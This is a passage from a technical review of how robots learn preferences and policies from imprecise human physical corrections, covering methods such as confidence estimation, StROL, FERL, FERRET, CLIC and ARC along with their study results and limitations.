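The factor w is the probability that the push is explained once the robot also considers the change in feature counts. The update matches the all-at-once update when w is 1 and leaves the weights unchanged when w is 0. The last term in the denominator models the effect of an unexplained push as random scatter around the current plan, and ν sets how narrow the scatter is. Because θ′ appears on both sides, the robot must solve the equation numerically.

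In an example with a single feature, the feature's count rises by 0.25, its weight starts at 0, and α, ν and the k in this formula all equal 1. The weight rises to 0.24, almost the full update, if p is 0.9, and to 0.04 if p is 0.1.

The designer can choose any value for λ, as long as the robot uses the same value during the task as the designer used to fit the curves. Choosing ν is harder. If it is very small or very large, the last term vanishes and the robot learns from every push. Bobu and colleagues tune ν on the recorded pushes and say they cannot yet do this automatically.

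### Tests with real pushes

Their main illustration resembles the example at the start of this section. The robot has a feature for the cup's distance from the table, and a person repeatedly pushes the arm to keep the cup upright. With a fixed β, the robot keeps changing its weight on distance, and the arm swings up and down. When the robot estimates β instead, its confidence drops immediately, the weight hardly changes and the motion stays smooth. If the person pushes the cup down towards the table, both versions learn the correct weight. Neither can learn to keep the cup upright, because the robot has no feature for that, so estimating β only limits how much those pushes distort the weight on distance.

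To test whether β separates the two kinds of push more generally, Bobu and colleagues recorded 12 people correcting a JACO2 arm. The arm followed a fixed path without learning, and each person pushed it once per run to change the cup's angle, its distance from the table, or its distance from the person. The researchers then analysed the recordings with different sets of features in the robot's model, so the same push could count as explained in one analysis and unexplained in another.

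Pushes the robot could explain had a higher β on average (F(1,521) = 9.91, p = 0.0017). Unexplained pushes mostly had a β near zero, but they still changed the known features noticeably, so a robot that learned from every push would have learned false preferences from them.

A difference in averages doesn't show how often the robot would classify a single push correctly. The F value implies that whether a push was explained accounts for only about 2% of the variation in β. This probably understates how useful β is, since nearly perfect pushes can produce extremely large values of β, and a few of these can dominate the variation. But β varied widely among explained pushes, and Bobu and colleagues do not report how many of them the robot would have dismissed.

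They then ran a user study with 12 people, ten of whom had technical backgrounds. The arm carried a cup too high in two tasks and held it at the wrong angle in the other two. For each fault, the robot could represent the relevant feature in one task but not in the other. Every participant used both a fixed β and an estimated β, without knowing how either worked. They did a practice round of each task, then two recorded rounds.

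| Measure | Robot knew the feature | Robot lacked the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between the ideal and actual feature counts | No significant difference (p = 0.9991) | Smaller with estimated β (p = 0.001) |
| Distance the weights travelled | No significant difference (p = 0.1584) | Shorter with estimated β (p = 0.0025) |

The robot with an estimated β still learned when it should (left-hand column), so it did not avoid false learning (right-hand column) merely by ignoring every push. Participants also reported less unintended learning with this robot (p = 0.0046, although the degrees of freedom in the paper would give about 0.02). They did not rate it significantly better at completing the task or at understanding what they wanted.

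This is better evidence than the one-at-a-time study in one respect, because the researchers hadn't explained a rule that participants could adapt their pushes to. But the researchers had already fitted curves for the features in the tasks. A robot with a new feature would need new recordings, and the study doesn't show how well the old curves would work without them. Bobu and colleagues also didn't compare their method with the one-at-a-time rule.

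### Clumsy people and convincing mistakes

A low β can mean that the robot lacks a feature or that the person pushed badly. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot tell a missing feature from a wrong model of how people behave. This matters because the robot should ignore the push if a feature is missing, but try to work out what the person meant if they pushed clumsily.

A demonstration can be poor even when the person isn't clumsy. In the part of their work on demonstrations, Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to guide the arm from a cupboard to the table while keeping the cup close to the table. The feature added up the cup's distance from the table along the path, so the ideal path dropped straight to the tabletop and stayed just above it. Most people lowered the cup gradually, which looked more natural but scored poorly on this feature. A single demonstration didn't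 clearly identify the right weights, but all 12 together did.

The assumption about the smallest push can also fail for a physical reason. A robot calculates u* as if every combination of joint torques were available, but a person sitting beside a table may be unable to reach over the arm and press straight down. They have to push at an angle, and the robot infers from the angle that they wanted something else. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* describes the general problem, in which the robot is wrong about what the person could have done.

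The opposite error, high confidence in a wrong feature, is harder to notice. In another test, the 12 people had to keep the cup away from their bodies, and the robot had no feature for that. From one starting position, their demonstrations matched none of the robot's features and its confidence was low, as it should have been. From another, some people also moved the cup well clear of a laptop, for which the robot had a feature. From one of these demonstrations, it inferred with high confidence that the person wanted to avoid the laptop. Others ignored the laptop and took the shortest path that avoided their bodies, and for one of these demonstrations the robot's confidence was low in every set of weights. When the robot combined all 12 demonstrations, its confidence was low overall but still slightly higher for the laptop.

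Having more features makes it harder for the robot to recognize a push it cannot explain. A single feature always leaves part of a three-dimensional push unexplained, but three suitable features can account for any push. Estimating β for each feature separately helps, but with more features, one is more likely to lie in nearly the same direction as the push. Bobu and colleagues call this a fundamental problem. They propose more varied input, because a wrong feature that explains one correction is unlikely to explain them all, but someone who pushes only once or twice doesn't provide that variety.

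Instead of ignoring the person when its confidence is low, a robot could stop and ask for clarification, as Bobu and colleagues suggest. Merker and colleagues develop this idea for demonstrations. Their robot looks for features whose values vary widely between demonstrations, because a feature that people consistently care about should vary little. It then describes its uncertainty in words and asks for a demonstration that addresses it. In simulation and in a user study with a real arm, the robot recovered people's preferences significantly better with these targeted questions than with random ones. It can only ask about features it already has, so this helps with neglected features but not missing ones.

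Speech can also replace the guess based on effort. In the method of Abi Nader and colleagues, the person's words set the variance of the prior on each feature's weight before the robot interprets the push. The variance is α(1 + ε) for a feature the words concern and αε for one they don't, where ε is a small constant. With ε at 0.1, a relevant weight has eleven times the variance of an irrelevant one, so the same push moves it much further. The method doesn't penalise a person for pushing at an awkward angle, and it would have distinguished "away from me" from "away from the laptop" if the robot had a feature for each.

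### Training the update rule on imperfect people

If the robot has the right features and the person is merely clumsy, discarding the push wastes information. StROL (Stabilized and Robust Online Learning) instead changes the update so that more imperfect pushes move the weights in the right direction.

Mehta and colleagues treat learning as a dynamical system, meaning something whose state changes step by step according to a rule. The state here is the robot's estimate θ, and it should settle at the true weights θ*. Let e = θ* − θ be the current error and g the direction in which a push moves the weights. In their version, g compares the features of the robot's next position with and without the push, instead of comparing two whole paths. After the update, the error is e − αg. Its squared size has fallen if

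α²‖g‖² − 2α(e · g) < 0

This is the earlier condition for when a push helps, with its terms rearranged. It comes from Lyapunov analysis, in which finding a quantity that keeps decreasing shows that a system will settle. Mehta and colleagues call the set of pushes that satisfy the condition the basin of attraction. One such push only brings the weights closer to their true values. For the weights to reach those values, the person has to keep giving pushes that satisfy the condition as the error shrinks.

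The designer can't change the person's pushes, so StROL changes g. It adds a correction ĝ, which a small neural network calculates from the robot's position, the push and the current weights:

g̃ = g + ĝ

Mehta and colleagues train the network before anyone touches the robot:

1. They draw a set of true weights from a prior, which lists the preferences that people are likely to have, and choose a starting position and a starting estimate.
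2. They find the ideal push, the one whose ordinary update would bring the estimate closest to the true weights.
3. They add random noise to this push, and can also add a constant bias.
4. After generating many such examples, they adjust the network to make the left-hand side of the condition, with g̃ in place of g, as low as possible in total.

The training is an ordinary least-squares problem of predicting the true weights, which differs slightly from the stated aim of getting as many pushes as possible into the basin of attraction. The left-hand side equals the squared error after the update minus the squared error before it, and the network can affect only the error after the update. The best solution to a least-squares problem is an average, so apart from a limit on the size of ĝ, the trained robot moves its weights towards the average preference of all the simulated people who might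 have given that push.

The network learns which of the likely preferences a push suggests. Suppose half of the simulated people want the arm to reach a plate and avoid a cup, and the other half want the reverse. The robot can then infer from a poorly aimed push towards the plate that the person also wants to avoid the cup, because no simulated person wanted to reach both. This is an efficient way to interpret a clumsy push, but the robot could misread a real person who does want to reach both.

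The limit on ĝ gives some protection. Because ĝ can't be larger than g, the network can cancel an update or at most double it, but it can't reverse the update's overall direction. Unlike the one-at-a-time rule, the network could subtract the whole accidental part of the light push described earlier, which changed the table count by 0.10 and accidentally changed the person count by 0.12. To learn this, it would have to train on corrections from people with that habit, but in the experiments Mehta and colleagues trained it on unbiased random noise.

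### Results with simulated people

They compared StROL with four alternatives: the all-at-once rule, the one-at-a-time rule, Bobu and colleagues' confidence method, and a network trained to produce the whole update by itself. During training, the noise was 25% of the largest possible action for the robot arm and 10% for the cars. They then tested all five methods on simulated people whose errors or preferences differed from those in training:

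| Simulated people | Robot arm | Cars |
|---|---|---|
| Same noise as in training, no bias | StROL better than the alternatives | StROL better than the alternatives |
| No errors | StROL better | StROL better |
| 50% noise and 50% bias | StROL better | No significant difference from the all-at-once rule (p = 0.051), the confidence method (p = 0.98) or the network alone (p = 0.80) |
| Preferences the prior did not lead it to expect | No significant difference from the three older rules | Similar to the row above |

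With the arm, StROL coped with much larger errors than it had trained on, and with a bias absent from its training. It lost its advantage when people's preferences differed from those it had trained on. This fits the least-squares interpretation. If there are only two likely preferences, a very inaccurate push can still point more towards one than the other, but StROL also shifts an accurate push for a third preference towards those two.

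The cars are a partial exception because large errors alone removed the advantage there. The result against the all-at-once rule was very close to the usual significance threshold of 0.05, so it does not show that the two performed equally.

These tests provide little evidence about the confidence method, which is designed to deal with missing features, because all the robots knew every feature that mattered. The tests could only reveal the method's drawback, which Mehta and colleagues identify as learning nothing from a very noisy person.

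### When real errors differ from the simulated ones

StROL had also trained on 25% random noise without bias before the user study described earlier. In that study, it did better than the one-at-a-time rule and the confidence method. The three methods differed significantly in regret (F(1.3,14.7) = 9.11) and correction time (F(2,22) = 5.60). Participants also found StROL more intuitive to teach and thought it learned better (p < 0.05 for both).

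So training on a crude model of human error was good enough to help with twelve real people, but it's less clear why. Mehta and colleagues do not report how participants' errors compared with the simulated ones. The best test of whether StROL handles errors well without help from the prior would be the one task whose preferences were outside it. Mehta and colleagues describe StROL's regret as consistently lower across people and tasks, which is encouraging, but their statistical comparisons combine all three tasks and so don't isolate that one.

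Suppose a real person pulls the mug towards their body on every push. A network trained on unbiased noise won't have learned to subtract the pull. If none of the preferences in the prior involve bringing the mug closer, the robot will probably resist the pull anyway, because it has learned that nobody wants that. If some of them do, every push will look like evidence for one of those preferences, and the robot may adopt it sooner than the all-at-once rule would. The simulations don't settle the matter, because they combined 50% bias with 50% noise and the results don't separate the two effects.

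In the doctoral dissertation *Robot See, Robot Do*, Mehta (2025) tested how strongly a robot should rely on the trained correction, ĝ, by multiplying it by 0, 0.1, 1 or 10 before adding it to the original update. A multiplier of 0 gives the all-at-once rule, and the earlier experiments used 1. When the prior was right, any multiplier above 0 worked about equally well. When the prior was wrong, StROL with a multiplier of up to 1 performed about as well as the older rules, but with a multiplier of 10 it performed significantly worse.

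This supports keeping the correction small, since a wrong prior then does little harm. But the result for 0.1 is puzzling. If ĝ can't be larger than g, a multiplier of 0.1 changes the update by at most a tenth, and it's hard to see how such a small change could provide the full benefit. Mehta doesn't discuss this, and the limit on ĝ may have worked differently in that test.

In another simulation in the dissertation, people changed their minds, giving two corrections for one preference and then three for another. StROL adapted and ended with lower regret than the alternatives, which did not catch up within three corrections. Rules that add up every push have to undo the effect of the first two before they can learn the new preference, whereas StROL can move quickly between preferences in its prior. Both preferences were in that prior, so the test doesn't show how StROL would handle a change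 to one outside it.

Designers could replace the simulated errors with errors from recorded corrections, such as those Wang and Fitzgerald used. StROL could then train on realistic habits, including biased ones. The recordings would be less useful for the prior, because in most such experiments the researchers tell participants which preferences to act on.

Mehta and colleagues also suggest that the robot could estimate how good a teacher each person is, and rely more on the trained correction when someone pushes badly. This would combine StROL with something like the confidence estimate, but it would inherit that method's main ambiguity, because a careful person whose preference is missing from the prior looks like a careless person whose preference is in it. The robot would then rely more on the prior when the careful person needs it to rely on the prior less.

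## Does the problem remain when corrections train a neural network?

When a robot's objective uses named features, the designer can see unintended learning in the feature weights. For example, the weight on closeness to the person might rise from 0 to 0.20 when someone only wanted the mug lower. A rule such as the one-at-a-time update can block that change. Many newer robots instead store what they learn in a neural network with thousands of parameters, none of which represents closeness or tilt. People's corrections are just as imprecise, but the robot has no separate feature directions onto which it can project them.

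Suppose a network gives each path ξ a reward R(ξ), and the robot trains it to score the corrected path ξ_c above its own plan ξ_r. Under the noisily rational model, P is the probability the network currently gives to that preference. A small training step with learning rate α then changes the reward of any *other* path ξ′ by about

α(1 − P) [∇R(ξ_c) − ∇R(ξ_r)] · ∇R(ξ′)

where ∇R lists how a path's reward responds to each parameter. For a weighted sum of features, ∇R(ξ) is simply Φ(ξ), and the formula reduces to the all-at-once update with a brake, since 1 − P shrinks as the network comes to agree with the correction. The brake doesn't separate the intended part of a push from the rest. In the earlier example, where each push changes the two counts by (0.25, 0.10), the first step with α = 1 would move the weights by 0.125 and 0.05, so the unwanted part is still 40% of the intended one. With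 features, the robot could at least drop the second term. In a network the terms belong to parameters, and dropping one has no predictable meaning.

The designer can still look for the error by testing the network's outputs. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) does this for reward models trained on synthetic preferences, because a neural reward has no "spurious" parameters to read off. Its test keeps the part of a response that matters and replaces the irrelevant part with one from a bank of 10,000 other responses. For a robot, the equivalent would be to compare the learned rewards of two paths with the same height and tilt but different distances to the person. But the designer must already suspect distance and find two paths that differ in nothing else.

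### Comparing a correction with its neighbours

In *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Mehta and Losey learn a reward without a list of features. They train three small networks that score the robot's state between −1 and +1, average the scores, and search for the path with the highest total. They assume only that what the person did is better than nearby alternatives.

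For a correction, the alternatives are the stretch of path that the person replaced and a set of random, smooth deformations of the correction itself, written ξ̂_c. Training minimises

−log P(ξ_c better than ξ_r) − average of log P(ξ_c better than ξ̂_c)

The first term has the problem described above, and the second may make it worse. If someone lowers the mug and accidentally pulls it in, one of the random deformations might keep the mug low but leave it further away, as the person wanted. The robot would then train its networks to score that path below the clumsy one. This follows from the formula, but Mehta and Losey did not test it.

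They acknowledge that their method needs people's input to be better than the alternatives on average, and that a persistent bias breaks this assumption. Their example is a teacher who can't reach across the table, so every demonstration stops short. They suggest combining types of feedback, because the same teacher could still rank two paths that go all the way. Likewise, someone whose wrist rolls on every push can still say that they prefer the level mug. The robot can already choose which paths to ask people to compare by looking for pairs on which its three networks confidently disagree. But all three learn from the same pushes, so they may share the mistake, and then the robot wouldn't ask about it.

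Mehta and Losey compared their method with coactive learning (the all-at-once rule) and with FERL, which learns missing features separately. Ten simulated people taught a real six-jointed arm, giving one demonstration and 19 corrections for each task. FERL also received ten extra movements for each feature it lacked. The table shows how the new method's regret compared at the end:

| What the robot knew | Stay near the table | Avoid the laptop | Keep the cup upright |
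|---|---|---|---|
| All relevant features | No significant difference | Similar to coactive learning, worse than FERL | Worse than both |
| Only the distance to the goal | Better than FERL, similar to coactive learning (p = 0.074) | Better than both | Better than both |
| No features | Better than both | Better than both | Better than both |

A correct list of features therefore helps, but an incomplete one can be worse than no list. However, the simulated people always corrected towards their true reward, so the test provides little evidence about accidental changes.

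The method also did well with 15 real people, five for each of three tasks. It had lower regret than all three alternatives when people taught the arm to keep away from the user, and lower regret than two of them in the other two tasks. Each person gave it two demonstrations, two corrections and two rankings, so the study can't show what the corrections alone contributed.

### Teaching the missing feature by itself

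*Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020) kept the weighted sum and used a network only for the feature the robot lacked. When the robot's confidence β that it can explain a push falls below a threshold, it stops and asks for *feature traces*. To teach "distance from the laptop", the person places the gripper above the laptop and leads it away until they are comfortable with the distance.

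The value of the feature should fall along the whole trace, so every pair of positions gives the network a comparison. A trace with 20 positions gives 190 comparisons. The network also learns to assign about the same high value to the start of every trace and about the same low value to the end. The robot then adds the new feature with a weight of 0, goes back to the push it couldn't explain, and applies the one-at-a-time update to it. FERL therefore has the same weaknesses as that update.

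The advantage is that the person teaches what the feature is separately from how much it matters. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022) points out that if someone steers a cup around a laptop once, the robot can't tell whether they want to keep the cup away from the laptop or simply prefer upright cups or curved paths. Traces that leave the laptop in several directions and at several heights help the robot tell these explanations apart.

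When the researchers provided the traces, a JACO arm learned the table and laptop features well from only four traces each, as tested at 10,000 positions across its reach. More complicated features required more traces. In all three cases they tested, the resulting reward was also closer to the true one than when a network learned the whole reward from demonstrations.

Twelve people with technical backgrounds later taught three features in a simulator by dragging the arm with a mouse, giving ten traces per feature. Their features had much smaller errors than untrained networks (p < 0.0001) and did not differ significantly from those the researchers taught (p = 0.096), though the sample was small and the researchers still expected some loss of quality. When the robot then learned whole rewards using these novices' features, its advantage over learning from demonstrations alone became less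 clear.

But entanglement can also occur while a network is learning a feature. Leading the gripper away from a laptop also moves the elbow and may turn the wrist, and the network can learn any of these movements instead of the intended feature. The network's full input had 36 numbers for the positions of the joints and objects and the orientation of the gripper. Bobu and colleagues found it "surprisingly difficult" to train on positions and orientations together, so in their main tests they gave the network only one or the other.

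They also had the robot choose between the two kinds of information by training a network for each on half of the traces and testing it on the other half. The robot chose correctly about 85% of the time, and a wrong choice made the feature worse. As an alternative, they suggest asking the person which kind matters, a coarse way of bringing back named features. Even asking wouldn't help if the person tips the mug the same way in every trace while teaching a feature about orientation.

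### Moving the laptop instead of the arm

Ngui and colleagues extend FERL with a method called FERRET, which lets the person correct the scene. The robot replays the same motion in extended reality while the person moves virtual objects until the motion becomes acceptable. The arm's posture, its path length and the mug's tilt don't change, so none of them can explain the correction.

In their simplest version, the robot describes each object by its position relative to the gripper, its type and attributes such as "open" or "fragile". One small network g scores every object's description r, and the robot combines the scores as

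φ = softplus(τ log Σ exp(g(r)/τ))

with τ = 0.5, before scaling the result to lie between 0 and 1. The sum works as a soft maximum, so the object with the highest score has the most influence. Because the descriptions use relative positions, moving a laptop 20 cm left has the same effect on its description as moving the gripper 20 cm right. The difference is in everything else. Moving the gripper also changes its distance from the cup next to the laptop, while moving the laptop leaves that distance alone.

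This is why scene edits let the robot tell the laptop from the cup in the earlier test, while arm movements did not. The simple version was also the only one that learned a consistent laptop feature from both kinds of correction. Two more flexible versions, which inferred the relations between objects on their own, tended to mark too wide an area as bad. They did better when the laptop mattered only while the robot carried an open cup, and their error was close to zero when the cup was closed. Ngui and colleagues ran each test with five random seeds and show the errors only as plots.

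The cleanest results depend on edits that move one object and nothing else. Such edits are easy to make in extended reality, but a person sliding a real laptop may also nudge the cup. If the fault is in the motion itself, such as a tilted mug, moving other objects will not correct it. Ngui and colleagues therefore present scene edits as an addition to physical corrections. It is not yet clear when people would choose to move an object rather than the robot's arm.

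### Correcting behaviour directly

Other robots learn a *policy*, a direct mapping from what the robot senses to what it does next, instead of an objective. An imprecise correction teaches such a robot a bad movement rather than a false preference, because a policy doesn't represent preferences. The robot may repeat that movement in any situation the network represents similarly. A policy also lacks an objective's weights, which a robot could use to find a different route for lowering the mug when somebody moves the table.

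The usual training method, behaviour cloning, treats whatever the person did as exactly the right action. Li, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues (2025), in *From Action Labels to Sets*, replace that single target with a set of acceptable actions. Their method, CLIC, assumes that the set contains at least one good action and trains the policy to choose from inside it. If a^r is the robot's action and a^h is the person's, one version of the set is a ball around a^h with radius

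(1 − ε) × the distance between a^r and a^h

At ε = 0.5, the ball extends halfway back to the robot's action. When the designer trusts only the direction of a correction, CLIC uses a cone that opens in that direction. Corrections in similar situations together narrow the set of actions that fit all of them.

In an invented example, the robot's action is (0, 0), with the first number for downward movement and the second for movement towards the person. The person wants (0.25, 0) but gives (0.25, 0.10). At ε = 0.5 the radius is 0.135, and the clean action is only 0.10 away, so it is in the set. The set also contains (0.125, 0.05), the point nearest to the robot's original action, which has the same proportion of unwanted movement as the correction. So the robot no longer has to copy the slip, but it isn't trained to leave it out either. If the person gives (0.10, 0.12) when they want (0.10,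 0), the radius is 0.078 and the clean action falls outside the set. Like the one-at-a-time rule, the method fails when the slip is large compared with the intended change.

Li and colleagues tested CLIC on simulated tasks with a scripted teacher. The averages below come from their results for the individual tasks (the paper's printed average for diffusion policy under direction errors, 40%, does not match them):

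| Teacher's corrections | CLIC, ball | CLIC, cone | Diffusion policy (copies the action) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 97% | 95% | 96% |
| Random error in every dimension | 94% | 91% | 34% |
| Direction wrong by 45 degrees | 96% | 88% | 30% |
| Only one of two arms corrected | 92% | 99% | 90% |
| Right direction, arbitrary small size | 0% | 93% | 2% |

The result for 45-degree errors is impressive, because at that angle the sideways part of a correction is as large as the part in the right direction. But the robot trained for tens of thousands of time steps, and the teacher could correct it on every second step, so the errors had many more chances to cancel out than if someone had pushed the robot only twice. Li and colleagues did not test a teacher who always errs towards the same side.

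In the test with one corrected arm, the teacher changed less than the task needed, and the cone left the robot free to improve the other arm. The tipping mug is a different problem because the person changes more than they meant to, without indicating which part the robot should ignore.

The best shape for the set also depends on how imprecise people are. With accurate corrections, CLIC's success rate fell when the cone was wider than 120 degrees, because the set then included too many bad actions. With 45-degree errors, it fell when the cone was narrower than 90 degrees, because the set could miss the good actions. A designer would need measurements of real pushes to choose a suitable width.

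On a real seven-jointed KUKA arm, CLIC succeeded in 80% of the hardest trials of pushing a T-shaped block into a U-shaped one, compared with 30% for diffusion policy with the same data. The person gave corrections with a space mouse, a knob that moves in six directions, so they didn't include the errors people make when they physically move an arm. In *Set-Supervised Diffusion Policy*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) later adapted the idea to diffusion policies, which plan several actions at once, and reported that it helps most with noisy data.

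### Using corrections to decide where to search

ARC, the method in *When, Where, and What to Correct*, relies even less on the correction itself. Singh and colleagues keep the robot's original policy fixed and train a small adjustment on top of it. A person supervises about eight to ten runs per task and nudges the arm with a space mouse when necessary. From these nudges, ARC learns when to adjust and which combinations of joint movements to try. The robot then practises alone, and a reward for completing the task determines the adjustment.

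ARC learns when to adjust by training a detector on the five time steps before each correction. This detector switched on in all ten test runs. A detector trained on moments during corrections never switched on when the robot later worked alone, presumably because those moments already showed the effect of the person's hand. In the marker task below, however, ARC's detector detected only 17 of 36 corrections held out from training.

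Singh and colleagues compared ARC with the original policy and with a version that copied the human corrections, using 12 trials for each combination:

| Successes out of 12 | Original policy | Copying the corrections | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking trays | 7 | 3 | 12 |
| Putting a marker in a groove | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Stacking cups | 2 | 3 | 8 |

Overall, success rose from 33% to 75% with ARC, while copying the corrections gave 31%, no better than leaving the robot alone. But the copying version could also move all seven joints freely, so the researchers trained another copying version with ARC's limits on direction and size. On the same recorded moments, its typical adjustment was 3.7 times as large as ARC's, and the two versions' adjustments often pointed in different directions. The researchers don't report how often this limited version succeeded, so it is unclear how much of ARC's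 advantage came from the reward.

ARC limits the damage a bad correction can do. When the detector is off, the robot behaves exactly as it did before anyone touched it. When the detector is on, practice can remove the accidental part of a nudge, provided that part makes the task fail. But a reward for putting the mug on the table, for example, would not penalise bringing it too close to the person on the way. ARC needs somebody to have already defined success, and a person who pushes a robot because it has the wrong objective is trying to supply that definition.

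Two lessons from reward learning seem to carry over to policies. A correction is better evidence about the direction of the desired change than about its size, and a robot does less harm if it limits what each correction can change.

### Unintended changes in large robot policies

The largest policies, vision-language-action models, turn camera images and written instructions into movements. *OopsieRecover* (2026) keeps such a model fixed and uses a second model, trained on images and text, to generate possible explanations for why a person took over. The inferred correction then steers the robot only in similar situations. This resembles ARC's detector, but *OopsieRecover* matches situations by meaning, so the correction can apply even if the objects have moved. If the explanation is wrong, the mistake could presumably spread to those situations too.

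*What Can One Sentence Fix?* (2026) examines spoken-style corrections to fixed models of this kind and calls it an open problem whether a policy can retain what a correction expresses and apply it elsewhere. It also finds a version of the missing-feature problem. Its method shifts the robot's movements by a set amount, which cannot express "the other bowl" however often the person repeats the correction.

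Undoing a wrong lesson may be harder in these models than moving a weight back to zero. *VLA-Forget* (2026) describes removing an unwanted response to instructions that targeted a person. Changing only the part of the model that processes images left some of the behaviour in place, and changing several parts together removed it most cleanly. The researchers knew which behaviour they wanted to remove, but someone who has accidentally taught a robot to tilt mugs may not know they have done so.

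Few studies measure such accidental lessons. Mehta and Losey report regret, and Li and colleagues and Singh and colleagues report success rates. Either measure can improve even when a correction also changes something the person wanted left alone, as long as the task's score ignores that change. Bobu and colleagues and Ngui and colleagues come closer by comparing a learned feature with the correct one across the arm's whole reach. But they test one feature taught from scratch, so their results don't show how a correction affects preferences the robot already had.

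The swapped-input test could fill that gap. Before and after each push, the designer would check which path the robot chooses from pairs that differ only in height, only in tilt, or only in distance to the person. A push meant to lower the mug should change the robot's choices between paths that differ in height and leave its other choices as they were. For a policy, the designer could run the robot in matched scenes and compare its movements in the same way.
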